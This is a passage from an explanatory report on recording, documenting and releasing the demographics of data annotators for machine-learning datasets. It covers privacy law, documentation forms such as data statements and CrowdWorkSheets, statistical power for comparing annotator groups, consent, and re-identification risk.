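This would also distort measured differences between groups. If real members of a group rated comments 0.2 higher than everyone else on a 0-to-1 scale, and the impostors rated them as everyone else did, the measured gap would be only 0.08. False answers could be part of the reason some differences between groups in published studies are small. A requester can reduce the problem by asking about workers' backgrounds before they know which answers will lead to work, as Prolific does with its profile questions.

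Some annotators may object to the purpose of the exercise. Díaz and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which developers bring marginalised people into a dataset without enough attention to how they will collect and use the data. For example, a company could hire transgender annotators to read abuse of transgender people all day for a few dollars an hour, then sell the resulting filter to websites the annotators don't use. The work would make the company's dataset more representative but distress the annotators. Better pay would answer part of this objection. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, reports that several industry teams have tried new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators.

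Developers can also promise more privacy than their plans allow. Díaz and colleagues imagine a project whose developers tell annotators that they will collect demographics to study disagreement between groups, and that they have taken steps to stop anyone linking answers to demographics. But comparing the groups requires linking the two at some point. An honest consent form would state who will be able to link them and for how long.

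### Cost, page limits and reviewers

Asking annotators about themselves is cheap. A three-minute survey of 100 people paid $15 an hour costs $75 in wages. Recruiting enough people from each group to compare their labels costs much more. Goyal and colleagues collected 382,500 sets of ratings from three pools, three times the 127,500 that a single pool would have needed. At an assumed five cents per set, the additional 255,000 would cost $12,750.

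Expert annotators cost even more. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images, and still struggled to recruit them. Others had trouble persuading funders that a fairer dataset was worth the money. When interviewees mention cost as a barrier to diversity, they usually mean the cost of this kind of recruitment, which doesn't explain why a developer who has already hired 50 people didn't record their ages.

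Page limits are now a weaker excuse for leaving out annotator details, since many conferences allow appendices of any length and a table of ages and genders takes a few lines. Reviewers' expectations probably matter more. The people Zhao and colleagues interviewed expected reviewers to ask for agreement statistics and to treat low agreement as a sign of poor data, even when the dataset was meant to capture disagreement. The interviewees did not describe reviewers asking who the annotators were.

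Authors may fare better in review if they leave out who their annotators were. A reviewer can object to the sample if a paper discloses that all its annotators were American men in their twenties, but has less to object to if the paper includes only the statement that "three annotators labelled each item". Journals could change this by asking every author for the information, since Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that authors tend to supply what submission guidelines request.

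The field's priorities discourage work on fair datasets. One interviewee called data "a second-class citizen in ML research", and others said that few conferences or journals prioritise papers about datasets. Some had never come across guidelines on collecting data fairly, perhaps because researchers often publish them outside the main machine-learning conferences. The interviews cannot show how common each problem is, because the sample leans towards North America and Europe, and people who struggled to build a fair dataset may have been especially willing to talk about it.

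### Which barriers forbid recording

Few of these obstacles amount to a prohibition.

| Obstacle | Does it forbid recording? | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform shows only worker codes | No | Add a short survey |
| Contractor's confidentiality terms | Yes, if the contract says so | Negotiate for anonymous totals before signing |
| Article 9 of the GDPR | Yes, for the listed categories, unless an exception applies | Record age, gender and education; seek freely given consent for the rest |
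| Article 4a of the AI Act | No, but it forbids passing the data on | Publish findings without the individual records |
| Hiring law | Sometimes, for certain questions before a job offer | Ask volunteers after hiring |
| An annotator's refusal | Yes, for that person | Report how many declined |
| Cost, page limits and reviewers | No | Ask a few questions and use an appendix |

Privacy law could help explain why NLP papers hardly ever report annotators' political orientation, at least for developers in Europe. It does not explain well why so few report age or gender, because Article 9 does not list either and developers can usually ask about both in an optional survey.

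## The forms that ask about annotators

Since 2018, developers have had standard forms for publishing what they know about their annotators. Some forms list the attributes to report, while on others a developer can truthfully answer with just the word "crowdworkers". Most are voluntary, and where a conference requires one, authors can usually answer "no" and still publish.

### What each form asks

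In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement, a structured description of its texts and the people behind them. They had noticed that NLP papers very rarely described annotators in detail, beyond calling them experts or crowdworkers. Their form includes the question, "What are the demographic characteristics of the annotators and annotation guideline developers?" They suggest giving age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant subject.

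Including the people who write the guidelines is useful for prescriptive annotation, because they decide what counts as hateful. The list's main weakness is that it leaves out politics and attitudes. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, these predicted labels of anti-Black posts much better than race or gender did. Bender and Friedman were mostly concerned with how people's backgrounds affect their experience of language, and the list suits that purpose better.

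McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the third version of the form in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version adds the number of annotators, their proficiency in the language of the data and, because the meaning of demographic labels changes over time, the dates when they worked. Developers who used both translators and labellers should describe each group separately. Developers should also specify whether annotators reported their own attributes or someone else estimated them.

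The guide also instructs developers to say so when they don't know something. A reader could then tell what the developer didn't know from what the developer left out.

When annotators have not described themselves, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend estimating their attributes from studies of a larger population rather than guessing each person's gender from their name. The estimate may still be wrong about the people who did the work. If a developer hires ten crowdworkers at random from a population that is 60% women, there is about a 17% chance that men will outnumber women.

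Information about annotators can also disappear when other researchers reuse a dataset. They are supposed to include a 60-to-100-word summary in their own papers, with a link to the full statement. In the third version, this summary should cover at least the dataset's purpose, languages and size. It doesn't have to mention the annotators, so a reader may have to follow the link to learn anything about them.

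*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, uses more general questions, written to suit any kind of data. One is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" For a collection of portraits, a developer would naturally give the ages and genders of the people in the pictures. The developer is also asked who collected the data and what they were paid, but "crowdworkers, at $15 an hour" would be a complete answer, without the workers' ages or genders.

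Data Cards, a template by researchers at Google, has fields for annotators' number, expertise, languages, locations and gender. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing machine-learning datasets, has a dataset card template with the heading "Who are the annotators?" Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, and its responsible-AI extension includes a field for annotator demographics. That field holds ordinary text, so a program can check whether a developer filled it in but cannot easily compare "mostly young women" with "70% female, 60% aged 18–29".

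Conferences have authors submit checklists with their papers. The ACL's Responsible NLP Checklist asks whether authors reported "the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population". The NeurIPS checklist asks what instructions and pay annotators received, but not who they were.

| Form | Who must complete it | What it asks about annotators | Format | If left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
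| Data statement (version 3) | Nobody, unless a publisher requires it | Age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages, training, number | Free text | No penalty |
| Datasheet | Nobody, unless a publisher or employer requires it | Who collected the data, and their pay | Free text | No penalty |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Nobody | How the developer chose them, and any demographic totals it has | Free text | No penalty |
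| Data Card | Nobody, unless an employer requires it | Number, expertise, languages, locations, gender | Free text under set headings | No penalty |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Nobody | Who they are | Free text, with a machine-readable tag for categories such as "crowdsourced" | The dataset stays online |
| Croissant responsible-AI fields | Nobody, unless a conference or website requires it | Demographics, platform, labels per item | Machine-readable fields that hold free text | The file still works |
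| ACL checklist | Authors submitting to ACL conferences | Basic demographics and location, recruitment, pay, instructions | Yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation | Organisers may reject the paper without review |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors submitting to NeurIPS | Instructions and pay | Yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation | Organisers may reject the paper without review |

### CrowdWorkSheets and the 20,000 tweets

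CrowdWorkSheets, the form by Díaz and colleagues, gives the most attention to how developers choose annotators. Its 25 questions follow a dataset through five stages:

- **Task formulation** (five questions): what is subjective about the task, what the developer assumes about annotators, how it worded and tested the instructions, and what risks annotators faced.
- **Selecting annotators** (six questions): whose perspectives the developer sought or excluded, and why.
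- **Platform and infrastructure** (five questions): why the developer chose the platform, what it paid, and how annotators could raise problems.
- **Analysis and evaluation** (four questions): how the developer judged quality, whether it looked for patterns in disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels.
- **Release and maintenance** (five questions): whether the labels may go out of date, who can use them, and whether annotators can withdraw.

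To show how a developer might complete the form, Díaz and colleagues invent a dataset of 20,000 English tweets for content moderation research. Annotators rate each tweet on a four-point toxicity scale. The table paraphrases the six questions on selecting annotators and the invented developer's answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should some perspectives have priority? | Yes, those of people with direct experience of online harassment, defined broadly enough to include forum moderators |
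| Would some perspectives be harmful to include? | Yes, those of people in hateful online communities. The developer excluded anyone who failed to rate several plainly toxic tweets as toxic |
| Did the developer select by demographics? | Yes, for a rough gender balance and at least 10% over the age of 65. It set no target for ethnicity, because annotators came from several regions |
| What demographic totals does it have? | The pool has a higher share of women and people of colour than the platform does. Detailed figures come with the dataset |
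| Could annotators' characteristics have affected the labels? | Yes, people who have experienced harassment may be more likely to call a tweet toxic |
| Does the pool include the communities a model would affect? | Yes, the developer chose people from the groups most vulnerable to online abuse |

A later user can learn from these answers that everyone in the annotator pool had experienced harassment, which a table of ages and genders would not show. If a model trained on the tweets flags more content than other models do, the choice of annotators is an obvious possible reason. But the user could not test this with the dataset alone, because it has no labels from people who had not experienced harassment.

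Only the fourth question asks directly who the annotators were, and it begins "If you have any", so a developer who never collected the figures can skip it. None of the 25 questions asks how many annotators there were or how many people labelled each item, and the invented answers don't include either number.

The invented developer put five quality checks in each batch of 40 questions. One told the annotator to give a particular answer, two repeated earlier tweets, and two used tweets the research team had already rated. The developer discarded any batch with two or more failures, which removed 12% of the data. An annotator who sincerely disagreed with the researchers about both of their tweets would therefore have the batch discarded, although the researchers had chosen tweets they expected everyone to agree on.

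Overall agreement in the example is low (a kappa of 0.25), but many demographic groups agree closely among themselves and differ significantly from the majority. The developer therefore publishes every answer with the demographics of the person who gave it, using categories broad enough that nobody is unique, and lets users decide how to combine the answers.

McMillan-Major and Bender instead tell developers to report demographics only for the dataset as a whole. This protects annotators better, but it rules out the comparison between groups that revealed the pattern among the ten annotators in the earlier example.

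The invented developer also tells annotators that they can't withdraw their answers later, because it has no way to link answers to individuals. If the published file therefore has no annotator numbers, users can't tell whether 35 harsh ratings came from 35 people or from one. They could calculate each group's average rating but not how uncertain it was.

### Three completed descriptions

Real entries show more clearly how useful these descriptions are to a later user. *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes the people who labelled 15,000 Reddit comments for the Singapore dataset, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite as an example of thorough reporting. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) includes a data statement for GAHD, a set of 10,996 German texts that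 people wrote or selected to trick a hate speech detector. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes one for a set of English sentences used to test such detectors.

| | Singapore dataset | GAHD | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 14 | 7, then 2 more for the last round | 10 |
| Gender | 10 women, 4 men | 3 women, 3 men, 1 non-binary person, then 2 men | 7 women, 3 men |
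| Age | 8 aged 18–29, 6 aged 30–39 | 6 aged 18–29, 1 aged 30–39, then 1 in their thirties and 1 in their forties | 6 aged 18–29, 4 aged 30–39 |
| Nationality | 11 Indonesian, 2 Malaysian, 1 declined | Not given | 6 British, 1 each Polish, Spanish, Argentinian and Irish |
| Ethnicity | In annotators' own words | Not given | 7 White, 2 Middle Eastern, 1 mixed |
| Education | Not given | From current undergraduates to a PhD | From high school to a research degree |
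| Experience of online abuse | Not given | Not given | 8 had been targets |

Haber and colleagues describe their annotators in enough detail for a user to check whether they suited the data. The dataset focuses on Singapore, but 84% of the comments came from a forum about Indonesia and under 2% from the one about Singapore, so a mostly Indonesian team was a better match than it first appears. The match is weaker for the 1,635 comments in Malay, since only six of the 14 annotators had at least intermediate Malay. If the researchers assigned three annotators to each comment at random, about 15% of these comments, or 250, would have gone to three people without that level of Malay. Malay and Indonesian are closely related, so these annotators may have understood much of the text anyway.

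The three annotators split two to one on 51% of all comments. On those comments, replacing one annotator could have reversed the label. Because Haber and colleagues publish the individual labels with annotator numbers, a user can check whether one annotator saw attacks more often than the others. But the paper gives the annotators' attributes only as totals, so a user can't tell whether men and women labelled differently, or how the attributes combine. With ten women and eight people under 30, there could be anywhere from four to eight women under 30.

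GAHD's data statement omits ethnicity and socioeconomic status, both on Bender and Friedman's list, without explaining whether anyone asked the annotators about them. It also omits nationality, although the dataset is meant to cover prejudice in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A user can infer that the annotators were highly educated and mostly young, but not whether any of them came from a migrant family or had lived in Austria.

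These gaps matter because the annotators at first disagreed about whether migrants from countries such as France and the United States counted as a protected group. The researchers decided that only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries counted, and an expert adjusted earlier labels to fit. In a later round, annotators marked 87 newspaper sentences as hate speech, and the expert overruled 40 of them. All the disputed labels came from one annotator. The data statement also describes the expert, who was the paper's lead author and a native German speaker in his thirties with a master's degree.

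The HateCheck statement is the fullest of the three, and goes beyond the standard list by reporting that eight of the ten annotators had been targets of online abuse. But the annotators' backgrounds probably had little effect on the labels, because the researchers wrote the test sentences to have clear answers and left out subjects such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. For 99.4% of the sentences, at least four of the five annotators who checked the sentence agreed with the researchers' label. For a user worried about positionality, the more relevant question is who wrote the sentences and chose the topics, and the statement describes those people mainly by their research experience and command of English.

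### How developers use the forms

Paul Röttger is an author of all three papers. Three examples cannot establish much, but they are consistent with the suspicion that good descriptions of annotators depend more on the habits of particular researchers than on whether a form exists.

The largest study of Hugging Face dataset cards is *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), by Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou, which covers 7,433 cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every section that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or the developers of popular datasets may put more work into everything. A completed section may still tell readers little, since a developer can answer "Who are the annotators?" with just "crowdworkers".

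The wording of the ACL checklist may partly explain why papers report some details much more often than others. The checklist asks about pay, instructions and demographics. An author who answers "yes" to the question about pay has a specific fact to supply, but "basic demographic and geographic characteristics" is vague enough that "all our annotators live in the United States" might seem sufficient. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the share of tasks for which papers stated whether annotators were paid rose from 37% in 2018–2021 to 63% in 2022–2025. The share with guidelines complete enough for someone to repeat the task doubled, from 20% to 40%. Reporting of age also rose, but only to 7.3%. These trends can't show that the checklist caused any of the changes, and authors may also be more willing to discuss pay than politics.

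The question leaves room to choose which details to report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues give the gender of their 12 annotators (five women and seven men), the five countries they came from, their academic positions and their fluency in English, but not their ages or politics. That seems reasonable for a task that consisted of extracting facts from research papers, but the same description would be too sparse for a dataset of political insults.

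Developers can also complete a form long after the labelling. Bender and Friedman wrote their first two examples in conversation with the people who had built the datasets, one of which contained hate speech labels for about 19,000 tweets. Some details were no longer available, and Bender and Friedman noted this. They recommend writing the statement at or near the time the dataset is made. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest drafting it before collection starts, when a developer can still add a question about annotators' age to the task.

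### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to prepare technical documentation that includes "labelling procedures" and the origin and main characteristics of the data (Annex IV). Article 10 also requires them to manage annotation and labelling appropriately and to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

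Neither provision mentions the identity of annotators, so a provider could describe its instructions, the number of labels per item and its aggregation method without reporting anyone's age or nationality. A regulator might argue that nobody can properly examine subjective labels for bias without knowing who gave them, but the Act does not explicitly require providers to report this. Providers also prepare this documentation for regulators, and do not have to publish it for researchers who might want to reuse the data.

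The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Providers of general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, have had a separate duty since August 2025 to document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to record who labelled it.

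## What a dataset developer would have to do

A developer who wants to record who its annotators are has to make most of the decisions before labelling starts. The steps, in order, are to decide whether identity matters to the task, choose which attributes to record, write the questions, get consent, recruit annotators, store and analyse their answers, choose what to release, and handle withdrawals. Most of the expense comes from finding enough people in small groups and protecting them afterwards.

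A hypothetical developer is building a filter for the comment section of a news site with readers in several countries. It pays 100 annotators to rate the same 50 comments for toxicity, from 0 to 1. Some annotators are harsher than others, and their underlying average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. Ten of the 100 belong to an ethnic minority that the comments often attack.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

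Denton and colleagues want developers to decide deliberately whether a task should draw on annotators' own judgement, based on the dataset's purpose rather than convenience. If annotators apply a detailed written policy, or if anyone can check their answers, the developer usually has little use for the annotators' ethnicity. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' backgrounds for subjective tasks, but warn against pressing authors to collect sensitive data when this is unnecessary, unsafe or inappropriate. Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that group attributes did not improve their predictions, and added that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and might violate the annotators' privacy.

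The news site wants to know what its readers find toxic, so it needs annotators' own views. Many of the comments attack particular groups, and annotators' identities have affected labels most on such comments. The developer should therefore ask annotators about their identities.

This step takes a meeting and perhaps a small pilot. A pilot can mislead, because people who share a blind spot will agree with one another. Wrongly deciding not to ask is harder to fix than wrongly deciding to ask, because the developer can delete sensitive information it doesn't need but may never find the annotators again. Whatever it decides, it should publish the reason. One sentence, such as "we did not ask because annotators applied a fixed policy", would let readers know the omission was deliberate.

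### Choosing attributes

Denton and colleagues suggest starting with the people a model will affect, especially those it could harm most if the annotator pool includes nobody like them. For the comment filter, these are the groups that commenters attack and the groups whose ordinary speech the filter might wrongly remove.

The developer also has to guess which differences between annotators will affect their answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends choosing these for each task. For one invented task, it lists churchgoing, Christian identity, and living in the southern United States or speaking a southern dialect as likely to affect answers. A standard form covering only age, gender and ethnicity would miss all of these. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which annotators' social media use and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem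 greatly helped predict their hate speech labels.

The developer in the example might settle on gender, age band, ethnic group and region, plus a question about whether the annotator has been a target of online abuse. It could pay a few people from the affected groups to point out what it has overlooked, but they might still miss the attribute that matters. Adding more attributes to be safe would create more comparisons that can look significant by chance and would make the annotators easier to identify.

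### Writing questions that work in several countries

Ethnic categories used in one country often don't suit another. "Black" and "White" are of little use for describing most annotators in India, and an ethnic Chinese annotator belongs to the majority in Singapore but to a minority in Malaysia. The developer could ask annotators to describe their ethnicity in their own words and then ask whether they belong to a minority where they live. The second question means much the same in each country, although it groups very different minorities together.

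Ready-made options fail within a single country too. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* and found that 38.2% had encountered questions about gender whose options did not fit them. The figure was also 38.2% for age, and 37.5% for sexual orientation. They repeat earlier researchers' advice to allow open answers about gender, separate race from ethnicity, and let people choose more than one option. The form also needs a "prefer not to say" option so that the developer can distinguish a refusal from a skipped question.

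The developer has to sort the open answers into groups before analysing them. This takes about an hour for 100 people, but is a substantial job for 10,000. Sorting can also bring back the problem that open answers were meant to solve, for example if the developer files "Minang" under "Asian, other". The developer could show annotators their assigned group and let them correct it. The developer should not publish the original answers, because an unusual self-description may be enough to identify someone.

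### Asking for consent separately

Agreeing to rate comments doesn't mean agreeing to have one's ethnicity published, so the developer should let annotators refuse the demographic survey and still do the rating for the same pay. The developer should also ask separately for consent to collect the information, use it and publish it. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), which presents a dataset of judgements about which faces look alike, reports that every annotator agreed to all three. The released dataset includes each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity.

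Annotators who distrust the request may lie instead of refusing. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 79.6% said they would answer untruthfully if they felt a question violated their privacy. Asked which kinds of question led them to do this, 52.0% named age, 41.5% gender and 32.2% education. The survey asked what workers were prepared to do and did not check any answers, so it cannot show how many recorded ages are false. However, the results suggest that on Mechanical Turk even an "ordinary" attribute such as age is unreliable.

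Huang and colleagues think requesters can reduce the problem by having a good reputation and explaining why they want the information. They also cite advice never to share personal information with third parties. A developer who plans to publish annotators' attributes can't promise that, so an honest consent form may put some people off.

Refusals add little expense but make the comparison much less precise. If 20 of the 100 annotators decline the survey, and four of them come from the minority, the developer is left comparing six people with 74.

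### Recruiting enough people from small groups

To compare two groups, the developer takes the difference between their average ratings. The standard error shows how far this difference would typically stray from the true one because of who happened to be hired:

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation between annotators, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If s is 0.3 and there are ten minority annotators and 90 others, the standard error is 0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/90), or 0.10. A measured gap is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.20 here. Many of the gaps researchers have measured are smaller.

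| Minority annotators | Other annotators | Standard error | Smallest gap distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74 | 0.127 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| 141 | 141 | 0.036 | 0.07 |

Hiring another 900 annotators from the majority hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten in the minority. Hiring 50 from each group, for the same total of 100, reduces the smallest detectable gap to about 0.12.

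Even these figures are optimistic. If the true gap were exactly 0.20, a developer with ten minority annotators would find a significant gap only about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. The true gap would have to be about 0.28 for the developer to have an 80% chance of finding a significant one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10, the developer would need about 141 annotators in each group.

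Asking each person to rate more comments doesn't remove this limit. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, a paper on planning psychology experiments, give the formula for the spread of people's measured averages:

s = √(between² + within²/k)

"Between" is the standard deviation of people's true averages, "within" is how much one person's ratings scatter around her own average, and k is the number of items she rates. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3. If each person rates one comment, the standard error of the difference between the averages of ten minority annotators and 90 others is 0.14. It falls to 0.105 with ten comments each and 0.101 with 50, but would stay above 0.10 even with a million. Collecting more ratings from the same ten people gives a more precise estimate of their averages, but doesn't show how typical they are of the rest of the minority.

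Extra items per person were more useful in the eight experimental methods that Baker and colleagues re-analysed, such as measuring reaction times, because each person's responses varied more than the averages differed between people. In the toxicity example, too, the first few comments per annotator are worth paying for.

Comparing combinations of attributes requires a much larger pool of annotators. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses a dataset with 726 annotators in the United States, which gives 103 to 146 people in each of six groups, such as Republican women. Adding a third attribute with four values would leave an average of about 30 people per group.

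If the minority makes up 10% of a platform's workers, the developer will have to screen about 500 people to find 50. At one minute each and $15 an hour, screening costs $125. For a group that makes up 2%, the developer will have to screen about 2,500 people, which costs $625, and the platform may not have that many workers available. The developer in the invented example by Díaz and colleagues pays people for answering screening questions, and so has to label fewer tweets.

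Recruitment can also go wrong after the developer has found enough people. People who falsely claim to belong to a group may pass the screening and shrink the measured gap between groups. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting minority opinions can unduly burden minority groups. An evenly divided pool would have 50 members of the minority, instead of ten, reading attacks on people like themselves.

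As in the earlier example of ten annotators, changing the pool also changes the labels. If the majority rates a comment 0.40 on average and the minority rates it 0.60, moving from a nine-to-one split to an even one raises the overall average from 0.42 to 0.50. The developer can recover the lower figure by weighting the groups (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60), or it may decide that the ratings of the people under attack should count for more. A plain average of the evenly split pool gives each group half the weight, whether or not the developer intended that.

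### Keeping labels and attributes apart

The developer needs annotators' attributes joined to their ratings only while comparing groups. The rest of the time, it can keep three separate files: the ratings under random annotator numbers, the survey answers under the same numbers, and a key that links the numbers to accounts on the platform. Few people need access to the survey answers, and even fewer need the key.

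A dataset developer would have to replace the platform's worker codes with random ones, as *A View From Somewhere* did. Huang and colleagues explain that a Mechanical Turk code belongs to a person's whole Amazon account, so a web search for it can turn up their full name, photographs and product reviews. Scrambling the code with a standard formula is not enough, because anyone with a list of worker codes can scramble them the same way and look for matches.

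Separate storage takes a few hours to set up. It usually fails because someone is careless, for instance by merging the files for an analysis and leaving the merged copy in a shared folder.

### Comparing the groups

The 100 annotators each supply 50 ratings, so the 5,000 ratings are not independent. If the developer ignored this, the standard error in the example (with a scatter of 0.3 within each person) would appear to be 0.02 instead of 0.10, and a gap of 0.04 would look significant. The developer should average each person's ratings and compare the averages, or use a statistical model that accounts for who gave each rating.

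Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured a similar error in tests that compare two AI models. They simulated a good model and a worse one, made by randomly altering 30% of the good model's responses, and drew human ratings from real datasets. For DICES, the chatbot safety dataset in which everyone rated every conversation, they drew ratings in two ways. One kept the same annotators across all the conversations, and the other drew new annotators for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. With 5,000 ratings, a test of the models' accuracy gave a p-value of 0.045 the first way and 0.019 the second, so ignoring who the annotators were made the evidence look stronger than it was. In a dataset of toxic comments that annotators had rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together in the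 simulation raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* uses a permutation test, which avoids most assumptions about how ratings vary. The developer shuffles the survey answers among the annotators, so that ten random people carry the minority label, then recalculates the gap and repeats the process thousands of times. If 2% of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02.

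Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four regions allow 1 + 10 + 10 + 6 = 27 comparisons between pairs of groups. Even if no real differences existed, an average of 1.35 of these would be significant at the 95% level. The developer should name the one or two comparisons it cares about before seeing the ratings, and present any others as suggestions for later research.

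A competent analyst can do all this in a few days. The most likely failure is an inconclusive result, which the developer may misreport as evidence that annotators' identity made no difference. For example, a measured gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10 is compatible with a true gap of 0.20.

### How a few attributes identify a person

Removing names does not make people anonymous. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 people, without their names. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. The list contained each voter's name, postcode, birth date and sex, and the last three also appeared in the medical records. Six voters shared the state governor's birth date. Three were men, and the governor was the only one of them who lived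 in his postcode.

Attributes that someone could match against outside information to identify a person are called quasi-identifiers. An annotator's gender, age, ethnicity and region are quasi-identifiers, because colleagues and acquaintances know them.

In the toxicity example, two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four regions make 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible combinations, or cells. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give the chance that someone is alone in her cell as

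(1 − p)^(n − 1)

where p is the share of people who fit the cell and n is the number of people. If annotators are spread evenly over the cells, p is 1/200 and the chance is 0.995^99, or 0.61. About 61 of the 100 annotators would be the only person with their combination. If the developer releases only gender and age band, there are ten cells, the chance falls to 0.9^99, and almost certainly nobody is alone.

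Sweeney proposed a standard for such releases. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it belongs to at least k people. With k = 5, someone who knows an annotator's gender and age band can't narrow the search to fewer than five people. A developer achieves this by merging categories, such as two age bands, or by deleting values. The developer has to check the actual table, since people are never spread evenly across the combinations. Even with ten combinations and an average of ten annotators in each, there is about one chance in five that some combination will have fewer than five people.

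A developer checking group sizes has to count people, not rows. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions recorded in a workplace, reports that its smallest group has eight members, above the usual threshold of five. But the fields that define the groups include each person's code, so the eight members appear to be records of one person. The same mistake is easy to make with a file of annotations, because someone who rated 50 comments takes up 50 rows.

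### Why small groups are most exposed

The figure of 61 is based on five ethnic groups of equal size. In the example, the minority has ten members, who are much easier to single out than the rest. The table counts the other 90 as one group and is based on an even spread of age, gender and region.

| Attributes released | Majority annotators alone in their cell (of 90) | Minority annotators alone in their cell (of 10) |
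|---|---|---|
| Gender and age band | 0 | 0 |
| Gender, age band and minority membership | 0 | 4 |
| Gender, age band, minority membership and region | 9 | 8 |

The same thing happens in whole populations. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* gives census figures for the area around Pittsburgh, where about 70,000 women are aged 25 to 29 and about 6,500 of them are Black. Adding ethnicity to the record of a Black woman in that age group therefore cuts the number of people it could describe by a factor of about eleven. The reduction would be far smaller for a woman from the largest ethnic group.

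An annotator who is the only person in her cell may still be hard to identify. If the platform has 10,000 workers and one in 200 fits her description, about 50 people match it, and an outsider can't tell which of them did the work. For this reason, some statisticians and companies argue that releasing only a sample of a population protects the people in it. Rocher and colleagues reply that a statistical model can estimate from the sample how likely a match is to be correct. They put the chance that Sweeney had found the right man at 77%, and calculate that it would have been 99.8% if the records had also included his number of children. They estimate that 99.98% of Americans would be identifiable in any dataset from 15 demographic attributes.

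Four coarse attributes are far fewer than 15, so the sampling argument has some force for a large crowdsourcing platform. It has almost none at an annotation firm where everyone knows who worked on which project, or for a crowdworker who mentioned the task on a forum, because anyone who knows that a person took part only has to search among the 100 participants.

k-anonymity has weaknesses of its own. Sweeney's sample table includes two Black women born in 1965 who live in the same area, which satisfies k = 2, but both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis. In the same way, if all five young men in a cell rated an attack on a religion as harmless, a reader learns how each of them rated it. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that anything an attacker knows about a person can serve for matching, and this includes the ratings.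 An annotator who complained online about three memorable comments, and described the ratings she gave them, might be findable in a file with no attributes at all.

### Choosing what to release

The developer does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Release | What a later user can do | Main risk to annotators | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool totals with aggregated labels | See who was in the pool, but not how groups differed | Low, unless a category has one or two people in it | Almost none |
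| Annotator-level labels without attributes | Combine the labels differently and measure how much individuals differ | Someone who knows a few of a person's ratings can find the others | Replacing the platform's codes |
| Labels joined to coarse attributes | Compare groups | Members of small groups may be identifiable | Checking every combination and merging categories |
| Controlled access to the full file | Compare groups in detail | An approved user may leak or misuse it | Reviewing requests for years |

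Even if a developer leaves out annotators' attributes, the ratings still carry some information about them. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes models that learn each annotator's habits from an annotator number alone. When the researchers grouped annotators with similar habits, the common demographic features differed between groups. The ratings probably reveal little about any one person, because attributes and individual labels are only weakly related in most studies.

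In Díaz and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer controls access to the data by requiring applicants to give their affiliation, contact details and intended use. The research team judges each request separately and is most careful with projects that put annotators' demographics into a model. If the researcher in charge changes jobs and nobody takes over answering requests, the data becomes unavailable.

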